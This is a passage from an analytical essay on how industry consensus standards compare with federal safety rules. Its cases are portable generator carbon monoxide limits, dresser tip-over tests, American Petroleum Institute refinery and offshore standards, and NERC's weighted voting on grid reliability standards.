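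Between 2003 and 2009, all readings at 74.8% of inspected plants met the voluntary limits. At another 18.1%, workers' exposure to at least one chemical was above the voluntary limit but still legal. A stricter law would affect these plants most directly. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran see the results as some support for a proposal that Congress let OSHA update all its limits to ACGIH's levels in one rulemaking. They did not estimate the cost of the update.

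These results favour a milder standard that everyone meets over a strict one that many companies ignore, provided the milder one is law. But the woodstove case shows that a voluntary standard can also change what companies do. The woodstove result is a share of certified products and the other is a change in exposure, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the incentives were clearly different. In some places the law required a certified stove, insurers asked for one, and UL checked the factories. A chemical plant that exceeds ACGIH's limits may face higher insurance premiums, but a small firm's premiums depend mostly on the claims of similar businesses. Workers can seldom sue, because in many states workers' compensation is their only remedy. Chemical suppliers can press a plant to be more careful, but they can usually protect themselves from liability by providing an adequate warning.

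## Portable generators and furniture: when a regulator must defer to a voluntary standard

The law prefers voluntary standards, so CPSC cannot replace one with a federal rule just because it could write a stricter one. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023), a proposed rule on carbon monoxide, this limit applies when industry has already adopted and implemented a voluntary standard for the same risk. Even if CPSC finds that standard inadequate or not widely followed, it must also find that its own rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk.

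An industry that wants to avoid a federal rule therefore does not have to match what CPSC would write. Suppose CPSC would impose a limit of 6 but would have to accept a voluntary limit of 4 as adequate. In the nine-member committee from the voting model, the members with ideals from 1 to 5 vote for 4. The other four prefer 6, so they vote no and wait for CPSC to act. The limit of 4 passes under simple majority but fails if it needs two-thirds. The higher vote requirement helps the strict members here, because it lets them block a standard written to avoid a federal rule.

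That only works if those members expect the regulator to act. If they think the federal rule may never come, they are choosing between 4 and nothing, and all nine vote yes. The generator rule, for example, has been pending since 2006.

ProPublica's *The Trump Administration Is Scuttling a Rule That Would Save People* describes CPSC as "hamstrung" by its duty to seek voluntary standards first. CPSC tells consumers that the arrangement saves public money, because the agency would need many more experts to write every requirement itself.

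### Two standards for one hazard

People use portable generators when a storm cuts off power to their homes. The engines emit carbon monoxide, which has no smell, at hundreds of times the rate of a car. CPSC counted at least 1,332 deaths from 2004 to 2021, most of them involving generators that people ran indoors or in garages. Deaths averaged 85 a year between 2017 and 2019.

A manufacturer can make a portable generator's engine emit less carbon monoxide, or fit a sensor that stops the engine when the gas builds up. CPSC first favoured low-emission engines. It paid the University of Alabama to build a prototype, and CPSC (2014) told UL that its staff were considering a limit of 100 to 150 grams per hour. In November 2016 it proposed a federal rule with limits of 75 to 300 grams per hour, depending on the engine, as Safety+Health's *CPSC extends comment period for rule on portable generators*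 reports.

Two voluntary standards followed in 2018. UL had convened a panel on generators in 2002, and at CPSC's request it later formed a task group to draft carbon monoxide requirements. According to UL (2018), the group's 37 members came from manufacturers, trade associations, universities, state and federal government, labour and fire departments. UL published the resulting second edition of UL 2201 in January. The Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association (PGMA) had its own standard, G300, but its technical committee began work on carbon monoxide requirements only in late 2016, and PGMA published them in April 2018.

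| | UL 2201 (2018) | PGMA G300 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Emission limit | 150 grams per hour | None |
| Shut-off at any single reading | 400 parts per million | 800 parts per million |
| Shut-off on a ten-minute average | 150 parts per million | 400 parts per million |
| Where the tester measures the gas | 1 foot above the generator | 1 to 2 inches above the generator |
| Rules to keep the shut-off system working | None on construction or self-monitoring | Durability, self-monitoring, tamper resistance |
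| Who drafted the requirements | Task group of 37 from industry, government and elsewhere | Manufacturers' technical committee |
| Who approved them | UL's standards panel | Outside stakeholders in a postal-style ballot, or canvass |
| Simulated deaths averted | 99.99% | 86.6% |
| Estimated share of generators complying in 2022 | 5% | 30% |

The estimates of deaths averted come from CPSC and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory. They ran about 140,000 simulations of how 511 real deaths from 2004 to 2012 would have changed if the generators had met each standard, using 37 house designs, three detached garages and 28 sets of weather conditions. With G300 generators, about 69 of the 511 people would still have died, and 54 of the survivors would have needed hospital treatment. With UL 2201 generators, the expected number of deaths was 0.04.

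Both figures are probably too high. In the simulations, the shut-off system always worked, which inflates the figure for UL 2201 because that standard does little to ensure this. The simulations also included few cases with the generator outdoors, which inflates the figure for G300 because wind can keep the gas from building up around the sensor while the exhaust drifts into the house. Outdoor generators caused 6% of the deaths in CPSC's records but under 2% of those in the simulations. NIST also ran two real G300 generators in an attached garage with the door open, and neither shut off. One ran for nearly five and a half hours, until its fuel ran out, and would have given people in the house severe headaches, nausea and impaired thinking.

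### Why the two standards differ

Voting rules don't explain the gap well. Both standards went through ANSI-approved consensus procedures, and the two ballots drew on some of the same people. In March 2017, while UL's panel was voting on its draft, PGMA's technical director wrote to the panel's members that PGMA would soon propose a much more effective approach and that it had invited all of them to take part in its own ballot (Harding 2017, in *Proposal for the Second Edition of UL 2201*).

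In letters dated November 30, 2017, CPSC staff voted yes on G300 (Buyer (2017), in *CPSC Staff Comments and Ballot on BSR/PGMA G300-201x*) and stood by an earlier yes vote on UL 2201 (Buyer (2017), in *CPSC Staff Comments on UL's Proposed Second Edition of the Standard*). These votes were consistent because voters did not have to choose between the two standards. A voter who wanted the stricter one could still prefer G300 to a manufacturers' standard with no carbon monoxide requirements.

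The people who wrote the drafts therefore had more influence than the people who voted on them. *Meeting of Portable Generator Manufacturers Association (PGMA) with staff*, by the CPSC engineer Janet Buyer (2017), records that in September 2016 PGMA was considering a standard that manufacturers could meet with either low emissions or a shut-off system, but that by February 2017 it had dropped the low-emission option. Greg Wischstadt, representing both PGMA and the manufacturer Generac, said that a "strong consensus" of more than two-thirds of members supported this. Members planned to vote on the proposal before outsiders received a ballot. Outside voters could comment on the draft or reject it, but manufacturers had already decided that it would contain no emission limit.

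A lower vote requirement would not have changed that decision, because a proposal with two-thirds support also passes under simple majority. About 25% to 30% of members opposed relying on shut-off alone, but Wischstadt said they were concerned about the system's durability.

PGMA's limits were a compromise between safety and convenience. A sensor that trips too easily will stop a generator that is running safely outdoors, perhaps during a power cut. Buyer (2017), in *Teleconference meeting with PGMA*, recorded that the association chose 800 parts per million to catch a rapid build-up of gas, and an average of 400 to keep the generator useful. PGMA's simulations showed that less than 4% of a user's haemoglobin would be bound to carbon monoxide when the engine stopped, and its goal was no more than 10%. But the level in the blood keeps rising after that because the gas is still in the house.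 In most of NIST's shut-off tests, the blood level peaked hours after the engine stopped.

Generac's *Comments on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2017) had based its case for shut-off on a stricter limit than PGMA adopted. In Generac's simulation, a generator in a kitchen emitted 4,700 grams an hour but shut off at 400 parts per million, after less than a minute, and the occupant survived. A generator that emitted only 125 grams an hour but ran for ten hours killed the simulated occupant. These results are a good argument against relying on low emissions alone, as CPSC's 2016 proposal did. They only weakly support PGMA's limit of 800 parts per million, and they do not show that a generator with a shut-off system needs no emission limit.

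Consultation did improve G300 in other ways. In February 2017 CPSC staff asked how PGMA would stop owners from disabling the sensor, and Wischstadt replied that manufacturers should not be entirely responsible for someone who deliberately defeats a safety system. The published standard nevertheless requires tamper resistance. It also requires the generator to shut off if the sensor fails, which UL 2201 does not. CPSC's new proposal in 2023 took its emission and shut-off limits from UL 2201 and most of its sensor requirements from G300.

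### Compliance, cost and the unfinished rule

UL 2201 is the stricter standard, but few generators meet it. CPSC estimated that 30% of generators sold in 2022 met G300's shut-off requirements, and that a sixth of those also met UL 2201's emission limit. If deaths fall in proportion to the share of safer generators in use, those levels of compliance would eventually prevent about 27% of deaths, while full compliance with G300, the weaker standard, would prevent about 87%.

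CPSC expected its 2023 proposal to prevent 2,148 deaths over thirty years. It expected a rule based on G300 alone, with better safeguards for the sensor, to prevent 372 fewer. Most of the benefit would therefore come from making some shut-off requirement compulsory, and about a sixth from the stricter limits.

PGMA disputes the compliance figures. It told CPSC that over 68% of the generators its members shipped met G300's shut-off requirement at the end of 2022. Its members are a small fraction of all manufacturers, although they account for a substantial share of sales. When CPSC recalculated the benefits assuming that 80% of all new generators already met G300, they were still more than three times the costs.

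Consumer Reports (2023) credited both standards with improving technology but noted that deaths had not substantially decreased. That is weak evidence against the standards, because a generator lasts about eleven years and most of those in use were made before the new requirements.

Manufacturers objected mainly to the emission limit. Generac argued that fuel injection and catalysts, which CPSC had used in its prototype, suit motorcycles better than generators because a motorcycle's movement cools its engine. The prototype's head gasket was leaking after 500 hours, but federal air pollution rules now required engines of that type to last 1,000 hours. A catalyst does little until it warms up. Generac also found that emissions rose again when a generator used up the oxygen in a closed room. It said that a shut-off system would save up to three times as many lives as CPSC's 2016 proposal for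 as little as an eighth of the cost.

CPSC replied that its proposal did not prescribe any technology and that some generators on sale already met the limit. It estimated that the 2023 proposal would cost about $39 per generator and bring benefits of $273, compared with an average price of $1,000, but upgrading the cheapest models could cost as much as 23% of their price. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2023), which speaks for small firms within the federal government, had already warned of a disproportionate burden on small firms when CPSC made its first proposal. CPSC identified only four small American manufacturers, one of which probably depended on portable generators for much of its revenue, and perhaps twenty small importers. Champion Power Equipment's *#GenerateAction* (2024) urged customers to oppose a rule that it said would "effectively ban" portable generators. That claim is hard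 to reconcile with the models that already complied, but most large manufacturers had no clear plan for meeting UL 2201, and CPSC proposed to give them only 180 days.

Champion also said that G300 protects against 98.3% of carbon monoxide incidents. PGMA had tightened the standard by then. *ANSI/PGMA G300 Revised Standard Reduces Carbon Monoxide Risks to Avoid Injuries* (Walls & Ceilings, 2024) reports that ANSI approved the new edition in December 2023. A marked-up copy from the testing company Intertek shows that one of the concentrations used to test the sensor fell from 810–850 parts per million to 610–650, while the ten-minute limit stayed at 400. CPSC's 87% estimate applies to the 2018 edition, so it may understate the current edition's effectiveness.

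Generac had asked CPSC in April 2017 to suspend its rulemaking while PGMA finished G300, citing the deference clause. CPSC did not finish assessing the two standards until February 2022. The clause cannot explain the whole delay, since CPSC had already taken ten years to get from its first notice to its first proposal. The wait also improved the proposal, because the 2023 version adds a shut-off requirement that manufacturers had developed, and CPSC expects it to prevent more deaths than the 2016 version as a result. But about two million generators a year went on sale in the meantime, and most met neither standard.

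The rule is still unfinished. CPSC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* lists it at the final-rule stage but gives no completion date. The only step left on the timetable was for staff to send the Commission a notice releasing the underlying data in May 2026. Staff are also assessing whether CPSC should adopt the UL and PGMA standards. CPSC (2025) announced that it would withdraw several other pending rules and act only where mandatory standards are "truly necessary". It still works through voluntary standards, and CPSC (2026) announced a stronger one for above-ground pool ladders in November.

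### Furniture tip-overs

The same deference clause applied to dressers, which can tip over when a child opens the drawers and climbs on them. By CPSC's count, falling dressers and similar furniture killed about 200 American children between 2000 and early 2022.

ASTM International, a standards body whose committees include manufacturers, testing laboratories, officials and consumer advocates, published the first edition of the voluntary standard, F2057, in 2000. For most of the next two decades, the standard covered only dressers taller than 30 inches. A 2019 revision lowered the threshold to 27 inches. A dresser had to stay upright with all its drawers open and empty, and then with a 50-pound weight on a single open drawer.

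A dresser could pass those tests and still be dangerous. Suppose it weighs 100 pounds and its centre of gravity is 7 inches behind its front feet, so it takes a turning force of 700 pound-inches to tip it. A 50-pound weight on a drawer 12 inches in front of the feet exerts 600, so the dresser passes. A 60-pound weight exerts 720 and tips it. If a child opens the other drawers, moving the centre of gravity 2 inches forward, the dresser tips at 500, so even the 50-pound weight tips it. The dresser also tips more easily on carpet, which tilts it forward, or when a child pulls backwards while climbing.

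Manufacturers could also ignore the standard. In 2016 IKEA recalled about 29 million chests and dressers in the United States that met the standard only if the owner fixed them to a wall.

Members of Congress introduced the STURDY Act (Stop Tip-overs of Unstable, Risky Dressers on Youth) that year, and parents whose children had died campaigned for it. CPSC meanwhile concluded that F2057 was inadequate and published its own mandatory rule in November 2022. The rule's tests simulated the combined effect of open, full drawers, a carpeted floor and a climbing child. The American Home Furnishings Alliance, a trade association, challenged the rule in court. Manufacturers argued that the tests were too complicated and that six months was too short to redesign their products. A more stable dresser may need a heavier base, longer feet or a lock that lets only one drawer open at a time, all of which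 add cost.

Congress passed the STURDY Act in December 2022. The law required CPSC to adopt a voluntary standard in place of its own rule if the standard protected children up to age six and its tests accounted for a 60-pound child, several open drawers, loaded drawers, carpet and the force of climbing. ASTM published a new edition of F2057 in February 2023 with a 60-pound test and separate tests for full drawers and a horizontal pull. CPSC accepted the new edition, which became binding on dressers made from September 1, 2023.

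ASTM adopted the stricter standard under its usual voting rules. These normally require two-thirds approval in a subcommittee and 90% in the main committee, and members must consider every negative vote. The 50-pound test had lasted more than twenty years under those rules, but ASTM dropped it within months of the federal rule and the Act. The high vote requirement evidently had not made a stricter standard impossible.

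It is harder to say how much the threat of legislation contributed to the change. The committee was already working on a revision before the Act passed, and CPSC's research had given it better evidence of how dressers fall. Manufacturers also had reason to fear lawsuits, since IKEA had agreed to pay $50 million to three bereaved families in 2016 and $46 million to another in 2020. CPSC had already adopted its own rule too, so the effect of Congress can't be separated from that of the regulator. Still, the new tests closely match the conditions in the Act, which suggests that legislation shaped the contents of the standard, even if other pressures had made the committee more willing to change it.

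The Act also gave the committee clearer requirements than generator manufacturers had. The deference clause does not define an adequate standard, and CPSC spent years determining whether G300 was one. The STURDY Act listed what a furniture standard had to cover, and manufacturers knew that CPSC's stricter rule would apply if the committee failed. They therefore had good reason to support a standard that met the Act's requirements, but not one that exceeded them. The new edition is less demanding than the CPSC rule it replaced because it tests the main dangers separately, while the rule tested them together.

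## Oil and gas standards: low common levels and permissive wording

The American Petroleum Institute (API) is the leading developer of safety standards for the American oil industry and also lobbies for it in Washington. It began in 1919 as a trade association and published its first standard, on drill pipe threads, in 1924. It now has around 600 members and nearly 700 standards and recommended practices. National regulators use them more than those of any other body, according to *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023).

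Makers of generators and furniture wrote voluntary standards while a federal rule was pending. Oil companies have done the same, but regulators have also copied text from American Petroleum Institute (API) standards into their own rules. API told the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) that federal regulations cite more than 100 API standards. The CSB investigates industrial accidents and can recommend changes but not order them.

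API holds ANSI accreditation, so its committees must follow ANSI's consensus rules. Companies outside API can take part, as can state and federal officials.

### How guidance took the place of a rule

In July 1991 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, proposed requiring every operator to run a safety management programme, with written procedures, training and accident investigations. API asked MMS to wait while it wrote its own standard. MMS agreed and helped with the drafting. API published the result in 1993 as a guidance document, Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), and MMS asked operators to follow it voluntarily.

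MMS and API surveyed operators in 1995 and 1996, and MMS judged them "well on their way" to having safety programmes. The surveys measured whether companies had plans, which is weak evidence that the plans worked. In 2006 MMS published a study of 310 incidents that had killed 13 people and injured 97. MMS traced most of the incidents to problems with four parts of a safety programme: hazard analysis, management of changes, equipment integrity and operating procedures. It proposed to make those four parts compulsory.

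The industry objected again. At a workshop in 2009, an operators' group compared the proposal to a hurricane because "both are disruptive to operations and are costly to recover from". API argued that the offshore industry had an admirable safety record, that companies needed flexibility, and that a detailed plan on paper would not guarantee better performance. The last point was reasonable, and CSB later made a similar complaint about the rule that MMS's successor adopted. That rule made RP 75 compulsory in October 2010, nineteen years after the first proposal and six months after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and caused a huge oil spill.

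RP 75 remained undemanding after it became compulsory. CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) criticised it for stating only that owners "should" require their programmes to be documented and reviewed. RP 75 also calls on companies to reduce the likelihood or consequences of accidents "where unacceptable", without defining "unacceptable". An inspector can check that a company has analysed its hazards, but has no basis in RP 75 for disagreeing if the company has decided that a risk is acceptable. British law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so a British inspector can ask what else the company could have done.

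In 2013 the regulator added four requirements that RP 75 lacked, including a worker's authority to stop unsafe work. The rule MMS proposed in 1991 might have been no stricter than RP 75, so the episode is better evidence of delay than of a lower standard. API could cause that delay by persuading the regulator to wait, without having to win a ballot.

### What the Deepwater Horizon commission heard

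The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, concluded that API's lobbying compromised its ability to set reliable drilling standards. An industry representative told the commission that API's proposed standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator" rather than "best industry practices", which the commission took to mean a level that almost all operators could readily achieve. The commission also concluded that shortcomings in API's standards had undermined the whole federal regulatory system, because the Interior Department relied on those standards for its own rules.

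The famous phrase comes from the testimony of one unnamed person. The commission did not back it up by comparing API's clauses with companies' in-house rules or by counting how many operators already met API's clauses, so it doesn't show how low the standards were or whether they had fallen. Someone from a company with expensive in-house rules would also have had a commercial reason to call the common standard low. But the remark came from inside the industry, and it fits with API's opposition to requiring safety management systems in American waters when many Gulf of Mexico operators already used them in the North Sea and Canada.

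The commission reported that from 2004 to 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. The two regions also differed in other ways, including their laws and inspectors, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of API's standards.

Some of the worst weaknesses were gaps in federal regulations, which had no meaningful requirements for testing the cement that seals a well or for the pressure test that checks whether the seal is holding. The commission partly blamed API for such gaps, but the regulator could have written the rules itself.

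### Worker fatigue after Texas City

CSB's investigations of refinery accidents are better evidence because they examine the wording of particular standards. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance, and some had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. CSB concluded that fatigue had probably impaired their judgment. In 2007, it asked API and the United Steelworkers union to lead the writing of a consensus standard that would at least limit hours and days of work.

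The union walked out in August 2009, as Occupational Health & Safety's *Steelworkers, API Part Ways on Refinery Fatigue Standard* (2009) reported. The union objected that management had too many of the votes. API replied that the union was trying to improve its bargaining position. The remaining members finished the standard, and API published it in April 2010 as RP 755.

CSB's *Draft Recommendations Evaluation for Public Comment* (2013) found that nearly every section of RP 755 used "should" for measures that a fatigue programme needs to work. A refinery could therefore claim to follow RP 755 without having a written fatigue policy, putting a particular manager in charge of it, assessing whether it had enough staff or considering fatigue when it investigated accidents.

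Many of the firm requirements concerned individual workers. Companies "shall encourage individuals to be continuously aware of their level of fatigue", and employees "shall" tell their supervisors when they are too tired to work safely. A company might satisfy the first requirement by putting up a poster in the control room. Research also shows that tired people are poor judges of how tired they are, as API's technical report on RP 755 acknowledged.

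RP 755 set loose limits on working time. In normal operation it allowed seven 12-hour days in a row, or 84 hours a week, while the federal rule for nuclear plants capped the week at 72. During a maintenance shutdown, RP 755 allowed fourteen 12-hour days in a row, whereas the nuclear rule gave operators three days off in every fifteen. RP 755 also allowed nineteen consecutive 8-hour shifts during a shutdown, which, according to API's own technical report, "exceeds by far the standard scientific recommendations". Long runs of shifts are especially risky during a shutdown because workers must then restart the unit, as they did at Texas City.

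API defended the looser limits in its technical report by arguing that a full fatigue programme would reduce the risk in other ways. But most of that programme was optional, so a refinery could use the looser limits without the safeguards that were supposed to justify them. RP 755 was still better than no standard, because a refinery that followed it would have had to approve an exception to keep operators at work for 29 days in a row.

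This criticism comes from a draft by CSB's staff. The board postponed its April 2013 meeting on the draft to investigate a fertiliser explosion, according to ArentFox Schiff's *CSB Sharply Criticizes API 755 and Seeks Public Comment*. API published a second edition of the standard in 2019, and this time the union took part in the committee's meetings. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021) records that the new edition changed several "should" clauses to "shall" and made the riskiest exceptions harder to approve, and that CSB accepted it in January 2021. The standard remains voluntary, and Seba (2019), in *Petroleum Industry Revises Standard for Reducing Workers’ Fatigue*, noted that each company decides how to apply it, "if at all".

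### Hydrogen damage after Anacortes

In April 2010, a heat exchanger burst at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and the fire killed seven workers. Hot hydrogen had seeped into the exchanger's steel and reacted with its carbon to form methane, which cracked the metal from within. This damage, called high temperature hydrogen attack, is hard to detect because it may be microscopic and confined to small areas.

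API's guidance on the problem, RP 941, contains a chart with a line, called a Nelson curve, for each type of steel. The steel is supposed to be safe at combinations of temperature and hydrogen pressure below its line, and damage is possible above it. Companies supply much of the data voluntarily, and Tesoro did not formally report its own failure to API.

CSB's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014) counted 27 uses of "should" in RP 941 and one of "shall". This count is a crude measure, since one requirement can matter more than twenty suggestions, but CSB also checked what the document left optional. RP 941 did not require a refinery to assess whether its equipment was vulnerable, measure actual operating conditions or choose a more resistant steel. Under one clause, a company "may choose to add a safety margin" below the curve. An inspector who found a heat exchanger running just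 below the curve, with no thermometer in the right place, could not have shown that the refinery had departed from RP 941.

Without a thermometer at Anacortes, Tesoro's experts relied mainly on the exchanger's design temperatures. CSB later used a computer model of the real conditions to estimate that the part that burst had been operating below the carbon steel curve, in the supposedly safe region. In the coldest damaged part of the exchanger, the estimated temperature was up to 120°F below the curve. CSB concluded that the curve was unreliable.

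API disputed the model, arguing that gas leaking around the exchanger's internal plates would have kept the steel near the failed weld much hotter, possibly above the curve. CSB replied that the gap was too narrow for that much leakage. Neither side can prove its case without measurements from inside the exchanger. But RP 941 was inadequate either way. If CSB is right, the curve was in the wrong place. If API is right, Tesoro could have learned that the exchanger was in danger had RP 941 required it to measure the temperature.

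CSB asked API to set minimum requirements, including checks on actual operating conditions, and to prohibit carbon steel above 400°F where the hydrogen pressure exceeds 50 pounds per square inch. API's next edition, in February 2016, added a stricter curve for carbon steel with welds that had not been heat-treated. It also added two "shall" clauses, but both covered how to carry out heat treatment. According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* of July 2016, the new curve still allowed conditions in which the Anacortes exchanger had cracked, and the board classed API's response as unacceptable. Three months later, it reached the same conclusion on RP 581, a related standard for planning inspections (CSB, *Status Change Summary*, 2016).

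### API's defence

API calls its mix of "should" and "shall" a "feature" of its standards. In its comments to CSB, it argued that refineries vary too much for a single set of instructions, and that a rigid rule could make some less safe. It pointed out that federal regulators also combine detailed requirements with rules that state a goal and let companies decide how to meet it.

That is a good argument against telling every refinery which steel to buy, but it is a weaker defence of "should" because, as CSB replied, a rule can make the goal compulsory and leave the method open. For example, a standard could require every refinery to analyse which materials would resist hydrogen damage without naming the one it must choose.

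API also defended its record on RP 941. It had revised the document seven times since 1970, and it said that carbon steel had rarely failed in countless hours of operation. Refiners do seem to use the curves. In a discussion published by AFPM, the refiners' trade association, companies described setting alarms to keep temperatures below the 2016 curve and replacing steel where necessary. These are the companies' own accounts, but they suggest that a document with almost no binding clauses can still change what engineers do. Where the curve is drawn may therefore matter more than how often "shall" appears.

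API tightened other standards after 2010. In 2012 it issued Standard 53, a firmer replacement for its recommended practice on blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that close off a well when the crew loses control of it. A federal rule made Standard 53 binding in 2016. As with the furniture standard, the committee acted after deaths and while a regulator was preparing its own rules, so the improvement can't be credited to the consensus process alone.

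### Industry dominance or the vote requirement

CSB's head count for the first fatigue committee helps separate the effect of membership from that of the voting rule. In its early stages, the committee typically had about 15 to 20 members from companies and their associations, one to three from the union and fewer than five others, including the consultancy that API had hired to write the technical report.

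The mix least favourable to industry has 15 industry members, three from the union and four others. Industry then has 68% of the votes, enough to pass a text alone under the two-thirds threshold that ANSI gives as an example. The other seven members could not pass a stricter text even under simple majority, which would take twelve votes, so lowering the vote requirement would not have helped them. A higher requirement might have, because seven of the 22 votes would be enough to block a draft under ISO's one-quarter test. The union could then have demanded firmer wording, at the risk of ending up with no standard.

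ANSI's one-third limit on any single interest is supposed to prevent this kind of dominance. ANSI approved RP 755 even though CSB's staff observed that the committee could meet the limit only if each company counted as a separate interest.

Two comparisons also point to membership. API issued the second edition of RP 755 under the same accreditation as the first, but the wording became firmer after the union returned. However, CSB had been pressing API for years by then, which could also explain the change. More than 50 organisations, including the union, OSHA and API itself, helped to write the second comparison, Z10, the ANSI standard for workplace safety programmes. It prints its "shall" requirements in one column and its recommendations in another, so readers can tell them apart. But Z10 covers general management duties, which may be easier to agree on than limits on shifts or steel.

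The voting rule may still have mattered among the companies themselves. The voting model predicts that unanimity, rather than a two-thirds rule, produces a standard that almost every operator can already meet. API's committees may have sought wider agreement than their formal rules required. The National Commission hinted at this when it wrote that API, as a "consensus-based organization", was "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution". Alternatively, most companies may have wanted lenient standards, and a simple majority would then have produced them too. The commission's evidence does not show which explanation is right.

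Industry control does not always lead to low standards. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose board consists mainly of industry chief executives. Its teams inspect each plant every two years, and its president reveals every plant's grade to all the utilities' chief executives in a private meeting. Plants with good grades pay lower insurance premiums. The commission credited INPO with helping to improve safety, although critics have questioned whether inspectors paid by the industry are always rigorous enough.

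The commission wanted a similar institute for offshore drilling, separate from API. But in 2011 API created the Center for Offshore Safety as one of its own units and kept the power to approve its board members. Delimatsis and colleagues found that only 11 of about 60 offshore operators belonged to the Center by March 2021. Offshore companies outside API are free not to join, while a nuclear utility that left INPO would risk losing its insurance.

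## Electricity reliability standards: an industry ballot under a regulator

An oil refiner can ignore an API standard unless a regulator adopts it. American power companies also vote on their industry's standards, but they have to obey the result. Under the Energy Policy Act of 2005, the non-profit North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts standards for the high-voltage grid and puts them to an industry ballot. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then reviews them, and the ones it approves become binding.

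FERC can approve a standard or send it back but cannot rewrite it, as the law article *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* explains. FERC can also order NERC to propose a new or changed standard that addresses "a specific matter". When FERC reviews the result, it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. FERC can therefore require a rule on a subject, but the industry writes it.

### How NERC counts votes

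Anyone materially affected by NERC's standards can register to vote, and those interested in a particular standard form a ballot pool for it. According to NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023), approval requires responses from at least 75% of the pool and two-thirds of the weighted vote in favour. The weighted vote excludes abstentions and, except in the final ballot that confirms the result, negative votes without comments.

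NERC sorts voters into ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, grid operators, large customers and regulators. Every segment with at least ten votes has a weight of 1. A smaller segment has a weight of 0.1 per vote, so a segment with four votes has a weight of 0.4.

NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) includes an imaginary ballot with 346 votes in favour and 116 against, across eight segments. Support is 75% in a plain count but 68.6% after weighting, partly because the 17 generators, most of which vote no, carry as much weight as 240 transmission owners.

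To block a standard in this ballot, opponents need more than a third of the eight segments' combined weight, or more than 2.67 segments. Four segments have ten votes each: grid operators, electricity marketers, government bodies and regional reliability organisations. If 27 of those voters, less than 6% of the whole ballot, vote no, they make up 2.7 segments, and the standard fails with 66.25% weighted support even if the other 435 voters back it. By contrast, if all 335 transmission owners and retail suppliers vote no and everyone else votes yes, the standard passes with 75% weighted support.

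Twenty-seven grid operators, marketers and officials are unlikely to vote together against everyone else. Plant owners are more likely to oppose a rule for power plants, and the generator segment has only an eighth of the vote in this example. But a large utility may own plants, transmission lines and a retail business, and it can register in each segment for which it qualifies. A rule that binds only generators can therefore lose votes in several segments.

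### The missing requirement and Section 321

In 2007 FERC approved FAC-008-1, a standard that covers how owners calculate the amount of power that lines and other equipment can safely carry. It also ordered NERC to add a requirement that owners identify the component that limits each facility and, for critical facilities, work out how much more power could flow if that component were no longer the limit.

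FERC's *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration* (2010) reports that a draft with the new requirement received 70.01% support in November 2008. NERC's rules at the time required a repeat ballot because some voters had attached comments to their negative votes. In December support fell to 57.37%, and the draft failed. NERC then restarted the project without the requirement, and the new version passed.

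FAC-008 shows how a high vote requirement affects a standard better than anything in the oil industry's record. A weighted majority still supported the draft in December, so it would have passed under a simple-majority rule. Instead, voters approved a weaker version that left out what the regulator had ordered.

It is less clear how much safety the grid lost. Opponents argued that the requirement served electricity trading rather than reliability, and NERC later took the same view. FERC replied that grid operators make better decisions when they know which component sets the limit, and that nobody would have to buy new equipment. Both arguments are plausible, since the same information helps traders and operators. But FERC had already considered the objection in 2007, and nobody had asked it to reconsider by the deadline.

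FERC ordered NERC to change its procedures in March 2010. NERC and the industry's trade associations protested that this would let FERC dictate the content of standards. FERC answered that NERC could propose a different solution if it worked equally well, but could not let a failed ballot cancel an order. A year later, FERC's *Order on Compliance Filing* (2011) approved NERC's solution, a rule called Section 321.

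Section 321 applies when a ballot fails to produce what FERC ordered. NERC's board of trustees can send the draft back, call a technical conference and require another ballot within 45 days. If the new draft gets two-thirds of the vote, it passes as usual. If it gets at least 60%, the board may still adopt it after inviting comments, provided the board finds the standard technically sound, practical and worth its cost, among other things.

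Lowering the threshold from two-thirds to 60% makes little difference. In NERC's hypothetical ballot, it raises the number of voters needed to block a standard from 27 to 33. Section 321.5 gives the board a stronger power, which is to adopt a standard without a successful ballot. The board can tell NERC's Standards Committee, which manages the drafting process, to write a standard that complies with FERC's order, or tell NERC's staff to do so if the committee fails. After a 45-day public comment period, the board can change the draft and adopt it. If the board thinks the resulting standard is unsound, it can still send it to FERC and recommend that it not take effect.

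A standard adopted under Section 321.5 cannot become an American National Standard, because it does not meet ANSI's requirements for consensus. NERC expected to use its new powers rarely.

### Solar, wind and battery plants

Solar plants, batteries and many wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output into the alternating current the grid uses. When lightning strikes a power line, the voltage may dip for a fraction of a second. An inverter can disconnect to protect itself, but if many plants do so at once, the grid loses a lot of power when it is already under strain. In October 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write standards for these plants, including a requirement that they stay connected during, or "ride through", such disturbances.

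The ride-through standard, PRC-029-1, covers plants that are part of the main grid and smaller plants of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts) that connect at 60 kilovolts or more. NERC posted a first draft in March 2024 and received 79 sets of responses (NERC, *Consideration of Comments*, 2024). It published a second draft in June and a third in July.

Before the August ballot closed, NERC's *Standards Announcement* (2024) warned voters that this was their last chance to approve the standard by the ordinary route and that the board might step in. The draft still got only 52.89%, according to the *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2024) from the New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC), which votes in NERC's ballots. In the same ten days, voters gave 76.11% to PRC-030-1, a standard for finding and fixing inverter-based plants that perform badly, so they evidently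 did not object to every new rule for such plants.

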